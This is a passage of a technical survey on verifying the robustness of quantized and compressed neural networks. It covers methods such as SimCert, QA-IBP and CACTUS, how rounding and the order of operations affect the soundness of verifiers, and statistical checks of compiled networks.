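The guarantee uses Euclidean distance, so it is hard to compare with the ε-balls of the exact proofs. IRS reached an average radius of about 0.565 on the CIFAR-10 network. If all 3,072 of the image's values may change at once, this radius covers changes of up to about 2.6 grey levels in each.

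### Certifying similar behaviour

*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) seeks a probabilistic guarantee that a network and its compressed version are similar, rather than a guarantee of robustness. For a tolerance τ and a share γ, it tries to prove that the two networks' outputs differ by at most τ on at least a share γ of the inputs in a region.

SimCert tracks the difference between the networks layer by layer, much as QEBVerif does, and bounds the final difference above and below by linear functions of the input. It then treats the input as random and bounds the probability that the difference exceeds τ. An earlier method, PROVEN, used an inequality that depends only on the range of the inputs. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also depends on the variance, which should be small when two networks are almost the same.

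In the paper's example, the input x is uniform between −1 and 1, the difference lies between the lines 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and τ is 0.5. The older inequality guarantees similarity on 13.9% of the inputs and Bernstein's on 23.6%. Both figures are very conservative, because the same two lines guarantee similarity on at least 77.8% of the inputs. The upper line never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one falls below −0.5 only when x is below −0.556.

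On larger networks, Bernstein's inequality gave larger regions than the older inequality. For a digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 neurons, where 15 pixels could vary, the average radius at a γ of 99.99% rose from 0.021 to 0.032. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues also compared their results with a proof covering every input. In that comparison, 30 randomly chosen pixels could vary, and the compression removed 1% to 15% of the network. Allowing exceptions on 0.01% of the inputs increased the radius by 9% to 20%. They state no bit-width for any experiment, so the results do not show how SimCert performs on any particular quantized format. Its formulas also account for changes in weights and biases but not for the rounding of intermediate values.

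A guarantee that holds for 99.99% of the inputs in a region offers little protection against an attacker, who can search for the exceptions. In a region with many dimensions, the exceptions can include a whole corner. Requiring each of 14 pixels to lie in a particular half of its range leaves only 0.006% of the region, so SimCert could certify 99.99% similarity even if the two networks disagreed on every input there. The largest errors are also likely to lie near the corners, where many small changes add up.

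SimCert's guarantee covers 99.99% of the inputs in the region and leaves out the rest. A smoothing certificate instead has a 0.1% or 0.2% chance of resting on a wrong estimate, but a correct certificate has no exceptions within its radius. SimCert's percentage also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over the region, and real inputs may not be. A guarantee of this kind can still be useful for random faults such as sensor noise if the noise resembles the assumed distribution.

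### The remaining check

Reuse saves work only if the right data from the first proof was kept. FANC needs the templates, IVAN needs the tree with its bounds, and IRS needs the random seeds and answers, which took less than two megabytes in its largest test. A certificate that records only the verdict "robust" is not enough. The reported speed-ups for IRS also leave out the time taken by the first certification, so they apply to an engineer who needs that certificate anyway or wants to compare many compressed versions. For someone who will deploy a single quantized network and needs no guarantee for the original, it is usually better to verify the quantized network directly. This can be fast if the network was trained for it, for example with the QA-IBP method of Lechner and colleagues.

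All of these methods still require analyzing the quantized network, and even the margin rule needs a bound on that network's quantization error. Certifying the quantized network therefore takes a second verification, but reusing the old proof reduces the computation required, often by a factor between 1.2 and 4.

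## Can a network be trained so that its certificate survives?

Training can prepare a network for the second verification, so that the proof is fast and usually succeeds. Training it only to withstand attacks is not enough. Yang and colleagues tested a ResNet-20 that an earlier method, ATMC, had compressed to 8 bits and trained to withstand attacks. Under randomized smoothing, their own ARQ networks had an average certified radius 3.5 to 13.9 times as large as the ATMC network's. The ATMC network classified noisy images about as badly as a network with random weights.

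Unlike defensive quantization, certified training computes bounds on the scores at every training step and adjusts the weights to improve those bounds. Lechner and colleagues use this approach to train the quantized network itself. A later method, CACTUS, trains a full-precision network so that a verifier can still certify it after rounding.

### Training on intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to enclose a network's outputs. It replaces every value in the network with a range, which has a centre μ and a radius r. For a neuron with weights w and bias b, the range of the sum has

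centre = w₁μ₁ + … + wₙμₙ + b

radius = |w₁|r₁ + … + |wₙ|rₙ.

The ReLU then acts on both ends of the range.

We reuse the two-layer classifier from the margin example, with h₁ = ReLU(0.9x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.1), h₂ = ReLU(−0.4x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.2), y₁ = 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂ and y₂ = −0.3h₁ + 0.9h₂. The input is (3/4, 1/4) and ε is 1/8.

| Value | Centre | Radius | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ before the ReLU | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.55 to 0.85 |
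| h₂ before the ReLU | 0.075 | 0.138 | −0.063 to 0.213 |
| h₂ after the ReLU | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0 to 0.213 |
| y₁ | 0.496 | 0.184 | 0.313 to 0.680 |
| y₂ | −0.114 | 0.141 | −0.255 to 0.026 |

The lowest possible y₁ is above the highest possible y₂, so the network is robust. The gap of 0.286 equals the true margin, because both scores reach their worst values at the same corner of the ball.

IBP is rarely this accurate, because it ignores the fact that different neurons share the same inputs. Take the function

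t(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which has the shape of a tent, with a peak of 1 at x = 0 and zeros at −1 and 1. If x lies between −0.6 and 0.6, each ReLU can reach 0.6, so IBP gives a lowest value of −0.2. But the two ReLUs are never positive together, and the true lowest value is 0.4.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that training can largely remove this weakness. They put the bounds into the training loss, so that the network pays for its worst possible scores instead of its actual ones. A common form of the loss is

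ln(1 + Σ exp(highest score of rival − lowest score of correct class)),

with the sum running over all rival classes. As training lowers this loss, the network changes until the IBP bounds are tight for it. With a careful training schedule, this simple method gave higher certified accuracy than more sophisticated ones. It has a cost, though. Melis, Martinez Del Rincon and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, point out that training purely on such bounds makes networks easier to certify but less accurate on unaltered inputs.

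### Intervals through rounding and saturation

QA-IBP, Lechner and colleagues' method, passes the ranges through the quantized network's arithmetic. The steps after a neuron's sum (rescaling, rounding down, capping and applying the activation function) never reverse the order of two numbers, so applying them to both ends of a range gives a valid range for the result.

The Q3 neuron from the first worked example has stored weights 6 and −3 and a bias of 19 on the accumulator's grid. If its first stored input lies between 9 and 11 and its second between 4 and 6, the sum lies between 6 × 9 − 3 × 6 + 19 = 55 and 6 × 11 − 3 × 4 + 19 = 73. Dividing by 8 and rounding down gives a range from 6 to 9, which represents 0.75 to 1.125. This calculation already includes rounding, so unlike the margin rule, it needs no separate bound on quantization error.

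For each wrong class, the training loss counts the amount by which the upper bound on that class's score exceeds the lower bound on the correct class's score, and it sums these amounts. The loss for an image is zero once the bounds prove that the network is robust on that image. QA-IBP rounds the weights and biases in the forward pass, so the bounds apply to the values that the device will store. Like ordinary quantization-aware training, it ignores the rounding when it computes gradients.

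The verifier that comes with QA-IBP keeps a list of boxes of inputs, starting with the whole ε-ball, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a box from the list and propagate its ranges through the network. If the bounds prove that every input in it gets the right class, discard the box.
2. Otherwise, search the box for a counterexample with projected gradient descent. If the search succeeds, report the counterexample and stop.
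3. If the search fails, cut the box in half along its widest side and put both halves on the list.

If the list runs empty, the network is robust. A box contains finitely many grid points, so repeated halving eventually leaves boxes with a single input, for which the ranges are exact. This makes the method complete, apart from one case that needs a small repair. If the correct class wins a tie at a single input, no attack exists, but the bounds don't prove robustness and there is nothing left to split. An image's ball can hold far too many grid points to separate them all, so Lechner and colleagues stopped after 20 seconds per image.

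### Success on small grey images, failure on colour

Lechner and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 8-bit weights and intermediate values, raising ε gradually from 0 to 4 grey levels. On CIFAR-10 only, they varied the weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step. The table shows percentages of test images.

| Dataset | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Certified, ε = 1 | Certified, ε = 4 |
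|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0001 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0001 | 86.3 | 80.0 | 59.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 30.0 | 28.4 | 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00005 | 39.6 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00001 | 83.1 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the same researchers had earlier reached 53% on MNIST and 36% on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 4, using an exact verifier and networks not trained for certification. Most of the improvement comes from the training. At ε = 4, a single pass of IBP and a gradient attack left 19.2% of the Fashion-MNIST images undecided, and splitting the boxes reduced this only to 18.5%. On MNIST, splitting settled another 0.04% of the images. The training also explains why twenty seconds per image was enough for networks much larger than those on which older exact verifiers had needed hours.

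The 18.5% of Fashion-MNIST images that are undecided have neither a certificate nor a known attack. The share of images that the network classifies both correctly and robustly could therefore be between 59.8% and 78.3%.

On CIFAR-10, the method produced either an accurate network with no certificates or an inaccurate one with some. Larger networks were accurate but had no certificates. The trade-off between accuracy and certificates is less severe at full precision. In *Certified Training* (2022), a full-precision network reached 35% certified accuracy at 8 grey levels, twice the largest radius that Lechner and colleagues tried.

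They traced the failure to saturation. Suppose the Q3 neuron above has a cap of 15 and sits deep in the network, where the ranges have become wide. Its first input is normally 10 but can be anywhere from 1 to 19, and its second is normally 5 but can be anywhere from 0 to 10. With the normal inputs, the neuron outputs 8, far from either limit. Over the full input ranges, the sum lies between −5 and 133, which becomes −1 to 16 after rescaling and rounding, and 0 to 15 after the ReLU and the cap. A small change in a weight moves neither end, so the gradient of the bounds is zero and training cannot narrow the range. In an ordinary ReLU network, the upper end has no cap, so its gradient is not zero.

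Weight decay probably helps because smaller weights give narrower intervals, which are less likely to hit both limits, but it restricts what the network can learn. Lechner and colleagues suggest choosing each layer's number range to fit the intervals instead of the ordinary values. At a fixed bit-width, this would make the rounding step coarser.

### A robust network exists with or without rounding

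Lechner and colleagues also prove that a robust quantized network always exists for data with a single input. The data points must be at least 2ε apart, and the ball around each one contains only inputs closer than ε. Each ball then holds finitely many grid points. For each such point a, the proof adds a few ReLU neurons that output the right label at a and zero at every other grid point. With z and a counted in grid steps, one way to do this is to multiply the label by

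ReLU(z − a + 1) − 2 · ReLU(z − a) + ReLU(z − a − 1),

which is 1 at z = a and 0 at every other whole number. The sum over all these points is a robust network. Its size grows with the number of data points and with the number of grid steps in a ball.

According to the paper, this is impossible for networks that compute with real numbers and have continuous activation functions. In its example, the data points −2 and 2 have the label −1, the point 0 has the label 1, and ε is 1. But the tent function t, which is a ReLU network, is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside that interval, so it gives the right sign at every input closer than 1 to a data point.

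The example comes from *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021), which proves a different result. The paper shows that a robust ReLU network exists for every one-dimensional dataset, but that IBP cannot always prove it robust. On the three points, any continuous classifier that is robust at every radius below 1 must be zero at −1 and 1. IBP then always includes zero in the output range for some interval strictly between −1 and 1, so the proof fails there. For the tent, IBP proves robustness around 0 only up to a radius of 0.5, although the network is robust up to 1.

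The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues consider data points spaced two units apart on a line, with alternating labels. At a radius of 0.5, where the balls around the points cover only half of the line, IBP cannot certify any network with one hidden layer on nine or more points.

The theorem of Lechner and colleagues is correct, but it does not show that quantization makes robustness possible where it was impossible before. It also covers only one input dimension and does not show that training would find the network. The grid does help with the proof, because splitting a finite set of inputs must eventually end, whereas a verifier can keep halving a real interval forever. For the tent, one split at zero is enough to prove robustness at radius 0.6.

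### Training against the worst change in the weights

QA-IBP trains for one chosen format. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) introduces CACTUS, a method designed to produce one full-precision network that users can quantize or prune to different degrees and still certify. CACTUS builds on SABR, the training method from *Certified Training*, which searches the ε-ball for an adversarial example and then applies IBP only to a small box around it. These bounds don't cover the whole ball, but they are tighter, and the network loses less accuracy. The final certificates are still valid because a separate verifier checks the finished network over the whole ball.

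CACTUS averages its training loss over the full network and a compressed version of it. For quantization, it uses a stand-in for the compressed version, because rounding has no useful gradient. Rounding with a step of s moves each weight by at most s/2, so CACTUS looks for the most harmful change that moves no weight by more than a limit η, and trains the network to have a low loss even after that change. Xu and Singh took this idea, adversarial weight perturbation, from earlier work on attacks.

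Write L(θ) for the loss with weights θ, and Δ* for the change within the limit that raises the loss most. If s/2 ≤ η, the quantized weights θ̂ are among the candidates for the worst case, so

L(θ + Δ*) ≥ L(θ̂).

Training that keeps the left side low also keeps the quantized network's loss low. This is the theorem behind CACTUS, and it is correct.

In practice, CACTUS finds the change by following the gradient, and the change it finds may be less harmful than Δ*. Suppose increasing a weight raises the loss slowly, while decreasing it first lowers the loss and then raises it steeply. The gradient search will increase the weight and miss the steep rise, but rounding may decrease the weight far enough to reach it. The inequality then no longer holds for the change that training used.

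Even with the exact worst case, the theorem would not provide certificates. It compares losses on training images, and a low loss on one image proves nothing about another. The loss also contains SABR's bounds, which cover only part of the ball, so a low value doesn't prove robustness even on the training image. And the theorem covers only rounded weights, not rounded intermediate values. A verifier therefore still has to check the quantized network.

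Xu and Singh tried several values of η on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| η | Full precision | 16-bit floats | 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.5 / 36.3 | 45.2 / 28.5 | 42.4 / 16.7 |
| 0.25 | 51.3 / 32.7 | 48.2 / 31.9 | 49.4 / 28.8 |
| 0.5 | 50.9 / 28.5 | 48.2 / 28.1 | 46.3 / 27.9 |
| 1 | 21.3 / 15.4 | 20.5 / 16.7 | 19.7 / 15.9 |

A larger η makes the network less sensitive to rounding but worse before rounding. They chose 0.25, which gives the best certified accuracy at 8 bits.

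Certified accuracy at η = 0.1 fell by more than half, although by the theorem this η should be more than enough. It covers steps of up to 0.2, so with 255 steps the weights could span a range of 51, far more than is usual in such networks. If the weights were of normal size, either the gradient search missed harmful changes or quantization did damage that the theorem does not cover.

### Why the reported losses are hard to explain

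The main experiment used a seven-layer convolutional network. Xu and Singh compared CACTUS with SABR, which does not account for compression, and with their own implementation of QA-IBP. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Dataset and ε | Training | Full precision | 16-bit floats | 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 98.8 / 93.4 | 96.2 / 74.3 | 88.3 / 15.2 |
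| | QA-IBP | 97.3 / 92.1 | – | 95.7 / 91.2 |
| | CACTUS | 98.1 / 92.9 | 98.0 / 92.6 | 96.1 / 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 67.2 / 31.3 | 68.3 / 17.9 |
| | QA-IBP | 71.3 / 58.3 | – | 64.5 / 56.9 |
| | CACTUS | 75.8 / 60.7 | 74.7 / 58.3 | 71.2 / 58.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.4 / 35.1 | 45.4 / 12.1 | 42.2 / 1.1 |
| | QA-IBP | 36.8 / 22.5 | – | 32.6 / 20.8 |
| | CACTUS | 51.3 / 32.7 | 48.2 / 31.9 | 49.4 / 28.8 |

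If the results are taken at face value, 8-bit rounding destroyed nearly all the certificates of networks trained without regard to compression, while networks trained with CACTUS kept most of theirs. Some loss is plausible because margins shrink as the perturbation ball grows. An ε of 0.3 on MNIST is about 76 grey levels, compared with one or two in the digit experiment of Giacobbe and colleagues.

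But the SABR networks already lost a lot of accuracy at 16 bits. A 16-bit float has 11 significant bits, so rounding changes a weight by at most about 0.05%, unless the weight is extremely small. A change of this size should hardly matter, yet certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 halved and clean accuracy fell by 12 points. The verifier can't have caused the drop in clean accuracy, because it isn't used to measure it. Clean accuracy was even slightly higher at 8 bits than at 16, although 8-bit rounding is much coarser. So the damage may come from some other part of the conversion, such as how it handled the layers that normalize the channels. The full-precision SABR networks closely match the figures in *Certified Training*, which suggests that the training went well.

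The same paper also reports much smaller losses. For a ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, SABR's certified accuracy at 4/255 fell from 18.7% to 16.5% at 8 bits. CACTUS fell from 18.2% to 17.3%, so it beat SABR by less than one point at 8 bits. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained with SABR had a certified accuracy of 41.2%, compared with 17.9% for the seven-layer network. The collapse evidently depends on the network, but the paper does not explain how.

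Some of the paper's other numbers are wrong. It reports a clean accuracy of 94.85% and a certified accuracy of 95.73% for one pruned MNIST network, which is impossible because every certified image must also be classified correctly. One appendix table lists the same results for SABR without pruning that another table lists for SABR with 50% pruning. The results are averages over three training runs, but Xu and Singh give standard deviations only for pruning. Nobody appears to have published code for CACTUS or an independent replication.

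The comparison with QA-IBP is also uncertain. The original method took five million training steps with 512 images each, or more than 40,000 passes through the MNIST training set, while Xu and Singh report training all networks for 100 passes. Even so, their QA-IBP network certified 56.9% of CIFAR-10 images at 2 grey levels, while Lechner and colleagues never got above 34.1% at 1 grey level. Xu and Singh's network normalizes the channels, which may explain the difference. Their result also means that the failure on CIFAR-10 is not inherent in QA-IBP. Tuning matters for certified training in general, as Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) found in *CTBench*, where nearly all such methods beat their published results once tuned fairly.

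QA-IBP comes within 1.5 points of CACTUS's 8-bit certified accuracy on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. In these cases, training with the rounding in place avoids most of the loss in certified accuracy. CACTUS is clearly better only at 8/255, where it leads by 8 points.

It's also unclear which arithmetic the certificates cover. Xu and Singh used α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier for ReLU networks in real arithmetic, but do not say whether they rounded the intermediate values. If they rounded only the weights, the 8-bit certificates do not apply to an integer-only chip.

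Other evidence that compression ruins certificates is thin. Xu and Singh cite *On the Feasibility of Compressing Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Vaishnavi, Krish and colleagues, 2022), but that preliminary study covers knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one, not rounding. In *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (2021), which used randomized smoothing, a quantized network on CIFAR-10 had the same certified accuracy as the full-precision one, 59% at a Euclidean radius of 0.25. This result shows that low-bit arithmetic need not ruin every kind of certificate. It doesn't contradict the collapse of the SABR networks, because its certificates are statistical and apply to the smoothed classifier.

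### A lost certificate is not a counterexample

Certified accuracy can fall because the quantized network misclassifies the unaltered image or because the ball contains a new counterexample. It can also fall when the network is still robust but the verifier can no longer prove it, because its bounds have become too loose or it runs out of time.

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the 8-bit SABR network classified 88.3% of the images correctly and had certificates for 15.2%. For the 73% it classified correctly but without a certificate, the verifier either found a counterexample or reached no verdict. Xu and Singh do not report how many images had each outcome.

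In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain why the provable part of a network's robustness can change separately from the robustness itself. A verifier can prove more within its time limit when fewer neurons have an input range that crosses zero. Pruning can reduce the number of such neurons because each removed weight removes a term from the IBP radius. On CIFAR-10, pruning networks trained on attacked images raised certified accuracy by 12.5 to 24.5 points, which the researchers attribute partly to greater robustness and partly to tighter bounds.

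Rounding could also make a network harder to verify. Certified training pushes many neurons to stay on, or to stay off, for every input in the perturbation ball. If the lower end of such a neuron's input range is just above zero, rounding the weights can push it below zero. The verifier then has one more neuron to split into on and off cases, and with hundreds of them it may run out of time, even if the network's outputs hardly change.

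Attacking the 8-bit networks would show which explanation is right. *Certified Training* reports both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for full-precision SABR networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, these were 35.7% and 35.3%, so almost every correctly classified image without a certificate had a known counterexample. At 2/255, they were 65.8% and 62.6%. If the 8-bit network with 1.1% certified accuracy also had only about 1% accuracy under attack, rounding would have destroyed its robustness, but if it kept 30%, rounding would mostly have destroyed the verifier's ability to prove that robustness.

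## Is the network that was verified the one that runs?

Even a proof about a quantized network covers only the version the verifier analyzed. To run the network on a device, one program exports it to a file, another compiles the file for a particular chip, and a runtime executes the result. Each of these programs can change the arithmetic slightly, and the chain of three neurons showed that rounding one value differently can reverse a verdict.

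### Simulated and native execution

Researchers often test quantized networks in simulation. The simulation rounds every weight and intermediate value to its quantization grid, but stores, multiplies and adds them as floating-point numbers. A native integer network does this arithmetic on the stored integers.

Simulated quantization in floating point can match integer arithmetic exactly. A 32-bit floating-point number can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, and the product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 2¹⁴, so a simulated sum of up to 1,024 such products has no rounding error if the scales are powers of two. Longer sums and other scales can introduce tiny errors. These usually disappear at the next rounding, but a value very close to a rounding threshold may land on the neighbouring grid point, a whole step away.

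Conversion software causes larger differences. Compilers often fuse operators, merging several operations into one to avoid storing intermediate results. Suppose a Q3 network adds the outputs of two branches whose accumulators hold 45 and 43. If the device divides each by 8 and truncates before adding, it gets 5 + 5 = 10. If the compiler fuses the steps, the device truncates only once, after adding, and gets 88/8 = 11. The rounding mode and when the bias is added can also change the result, as they did for the first Q3 neuron.

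A runtime may also change which layers are quantized. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) mentions deployment software that quantizes some matrix multiplications at run time so that they can run on an accelerator. In Rehman and Shafique's EEG experiments, the board instead kept some layers in 32-bit arithmetic, and its predicted class differed from the simulation's on 2% to 5% of inputs.

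Preprocessing happens before the network runs and is easy to overlook. Suppose the network was verified with pixels divided by 255, but the device divides by 256 because that takes only a bit shift. A pixel of 200 then enters the network as 0.781 instead of 0.784. The difference is about 0.8 grey levels, so if ε is one grey level, the input has already moved most of the verified distance without an attack.

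*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of detail for specifying a network. Each level includes the ones above it in the table.

| Level | What the specification adds | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the mathematical functions | the number format |
| 1 | the number format and the treatment of overflow | the order of operations |
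| 2 | the order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations for functions such as exp | the rounding rule and the hardware's special instructions |
| 3 | the hardware unit for each operation and the rounding rule | nothing, so the outputs match bit for bit |

A verifier that assumes real arithmetic needs only a level 0 specification. An exact fixed-point verifier also needs the format from level 1 and the rounding rule from level 3. It usually doesn't need the order of additions, because integer sums don't depend on it.

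### Why the order of a sum matters

Between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, therefore gives 16,777,217, which the format cannot hold, and the usual rule rounds it back to 16,777,216. The order of a sum then changes its result:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1. A graphics processor splits long sums among many parallel units, so the order of addition can depend on the software version or the number of images processed together, and can change between runs.

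A 32-bit integer accumulator holds 16,777,217 exactly. Integer addition never rounds, so every order gives the same total as long as no partial sum leaves the accumulator's range. If a partial sum does leave the range and the accumulator saturates, the total can depend on the order. A 16-bit accumulator has a maximum of 32,767, so 30,000 + 10,000 − 10,000 gives 22,767 from left to right, but 30,000 if the subtraction comes first. A guarantee for an integer network must therefore include a check that the accumulator is wide enough.

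### Soundness on paper and in deployment

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the network can produce where it is deployed, given the number format, hardware, software and order of operations used there.

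Suppose a verifier computes the sum above with interval arithmetic, rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and subtracts before it adds 1. No step needs rounding, so the verifier's bounds are both exactly 1. This is theoretically sound, because the true sum is 1. But a device that adds 1 first outputs 0, which lies outside those bounds. If the verifier had followed the device's order, its bounds would have run from 0 to 2, which includes both results.

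Szász and colleagues prove that this works in general. If the order is fixed and the verifier follows it with the same precision and rounding, interval arithmetic is practically sound. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the order that gives the lowest output, which they suspect is NP-hard. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find that order.

They then tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on digit classifiers they had built to behave differently in different environments. All ten missed a network whose answers depended on whether the device used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. All ten also missed a network that would fail only under rare orders of summation, though it worked normally in every environment they tried. The verifiers did catch an easier order-dependent network. On one GPU, that network classified 98.11% of test images correctly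 in batches of ten and 0.11% one at a time, so batch size can be part of the environment too.

Someone who controls a model's training can also deliberately make it behave differently once it is quantized.

Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier, but they mention fixed-point arithmetic with a bounded rounding error, as in the code that Aster generates, as a possible solution. Integer arithmetic removes the uncertainty about the order of operations, and the remaining conventions are few enough for a verifier to model exactly. In this respect, a guarantee for an integer-only device is easier to preserve in deployment than one for a floating-point network on a GPU.

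### Lipschitz certificates that include rounding

Floating-point networks need some other way to account for rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, extends a fast kind of certificate that rests on a Lipschitz constant. Let L bound how much the correct class's lead over a rival can change per unit of Euclidean distance. In real arithmetic, that rival cannot win anywhere within distance ε of x if

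lead at x > L·ε.

L usually overestimates the network's sensitivity, but Murray found that this overestimate isn't enough to cover rounding errors. Murray tested an earlier certifier whose formally verified implementation computes in exact arithmetic and assumes that the network does too. For three 32-bit networks, Murray found pairs of inputs that refute its certificates, with ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. For the same networks in 16-bit floating point, ε was between about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³, which is still small but about ten thousand times larger.

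At the usual radii, a search among ordinary 8-bit images refuted none of the certificates for these networks. The networks' rounding errors are very small, and most images pass the check by a wide margin. But the certifier does not check the size of the rounding errors. Murray altered the digit network so that these errors grew about a millionfold, while its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates. In similarly altered networks for clothing and colour photographs, the search refuted 204 and 370 certificates, respectively.

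Murray's new check subtracts two bounds on the rounding error:

measured lead at x − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

The program measures the lead at x in floating point, so the real-arithmetic lead there may be lower by up to E₁. Moving to another input in the ball can reduce the real-arithmetic lead by at most L·ε, and computing the lead there in floating point can reduce it by at most another E₂. This is a version of the margin rule. The error bounds E₁ and E₂ come from a layer-by-layer recursion like the one for δ.

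The guarantee applies only to networks of fully connected layers whose activations add no rounding error, such as ReLU. The hardware must round every operation to the nearest representable number and handle very small numbers in the standard way. A separate check must show that no input in the ball can cause an overflow. The error bound holds for any order of summation within a layer, so it avoids the ordering problem that Szász and colleagues describe. However, the machine-checked version of the proof covers only one order.

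The table shows certified accuracy, in per cent, for four of the six networks in the main experiment, all in 32-bit arithmetic. The last column uses tighter bounds, which Murray obtained by also running each network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the values inside it.

| Task | ε | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
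| handwritten characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.4 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| particle collisions | 0.1 | 62.7 | 59.1 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 |

Each check took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, and the new check rejected every certificate that Murray's earlier searches had refuted. Rounding errors grow with the values that enter the network. The Euclidean norm of a CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times the ε that the certificate has to cover, compared with 35 times for the characters. The two networks have the same architecture, so network size does not explain the large loss on CIFAR-10.

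The method works for unquantized 32-bit networks but not yet for low-precision formats, where rounding matters most. It certifies nothing in 16-bit floating point, because one operation can have a relative error of 1/2,048. Each first-layer neuron in a CIFAR-10 network adds 3,072 products, so the worst-case error can exceed the terms themselves. Real accelerators often add 16-bit products in a 32-bit accumulator, which is much more accurate, but Murray's theory does not yet cover this or fused operators.

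### Comparing the compiled network with its source

Another approach treats the compiled network as a black box. *ProCerDCL* draws random inputs from a ball around an image, runs the original and the compiled network on each, and counts how often they predict different classes. The user chooses a tolerable rate of disagreement, such as 1 in 1,000. The method accepts the compiled network if the count shows with enough confidence that the true rate is within this limit, and rejects it if the count shows that the rate exceeds the limit by more than a chosen margin. Otherwise, it gives no verdict.

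A few tests without a disagreement are not enough to show that the networks rarely disagree. If they disagree on 1% of inputs, 100 random tests will miss every disagreement 37% of the time. Showing with 99% confidence that they disagree on at most 1 in 1,000 inputs takes 4,603 random inputs without a disagreement, even when the number of inputs is fixed in advance. *ProCerDCL* checks its results repeatedly so that it can stop early, which requires wider confidence intervals. It used a median of 13,312 inputs per image in the main comparison.

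That comparison covered 21 combinations of network and dataset, each with two compilers and 20 images, for 840 cases in all. None of the compiled networks was quantized, so the disagreements came from changes such as fusion and reordering. With the limit at 1 in 1,000, the method accepted 817 cases, rejected 4 and was inconclusive on 19. The balls were fairly large, each with the largest tested radius at which an earlier test had shown that the compiled network kept the image's class on at least 99% of random inputs.

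The researchers also tested the method on two real, previously documented compiler faults. In one, the compiler replaced smooth interpolation between pixels with the value of the nearest pixel. This changed only 52 of 10,000 predictions on unaltered test images, but in the balls around 30 images, the faulty network misclassified 6.5% of random inputs that the original classified correctly. *ProCerDCL* rejected the faulty version and accepted the repaired one on all 30 images. The other fault affected a vision transformer in 16-bit arithmetic and changed 1,942 of 10,000 predictions on unaltered images. The method rejected that network on 21 of 30 images but accepted it on three, because the fault hardly affected the inputs around those images.

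The statistics assume that inputs are random and independent, and that the network always gives the same answer to the same input, whatever else is in the batch. In the researchers' tests of the second assumption, rearranging a batch never changed an answer. But in two networks compiled with NVIDIA's TensorRT, running images singly instead of in batches of 256 changed 5 of about 50,000 answers. TensorRT uses different code for different batch sizes, so a result obtained at one batch size does not strictly apply at another.

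An engineer could use the same test to compare a simulated quantized network with its native version. *ProCerDCL* includes native 8-bit networks only in tests of how much random noise a single network tolerates. The typical tolerated radius was 9.5 natively and 10.6 in simulation for one network, and 26.0 natively and 24.4 in simulation for another.

As with SimCert's guarantee, an attacker can search for the rare exceptions, so this kind of agreement does not show that a worst-case certificate for the simulated network also holds for the native one.

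### How large are the networks with such proofs?

Proofs that account for the running network's arithmetic still cover only small networks. According to Murray, the floating-point benchmark that Manino and colleagues built for program verifiers includes networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and the verifiers solve few of its problems. Murray's own networks have at least 216,000 parameters, and one with five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each has about 4.2 million weights. For integer arithmetic, the digit classifier in the 2020 study that counted lost guarantees and the largest controller in Aster's tests each have roughly 50,000 parameters.

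Lipschitz certificates that assume real arithmetic now cover networks with a billion parameters. Statistical methods that run the network can also handle large networks. The image classifiers in *ProCerDCL* have up to 80 million parameters, and randomized smoothing has certified an 8-bit ResNet-50.

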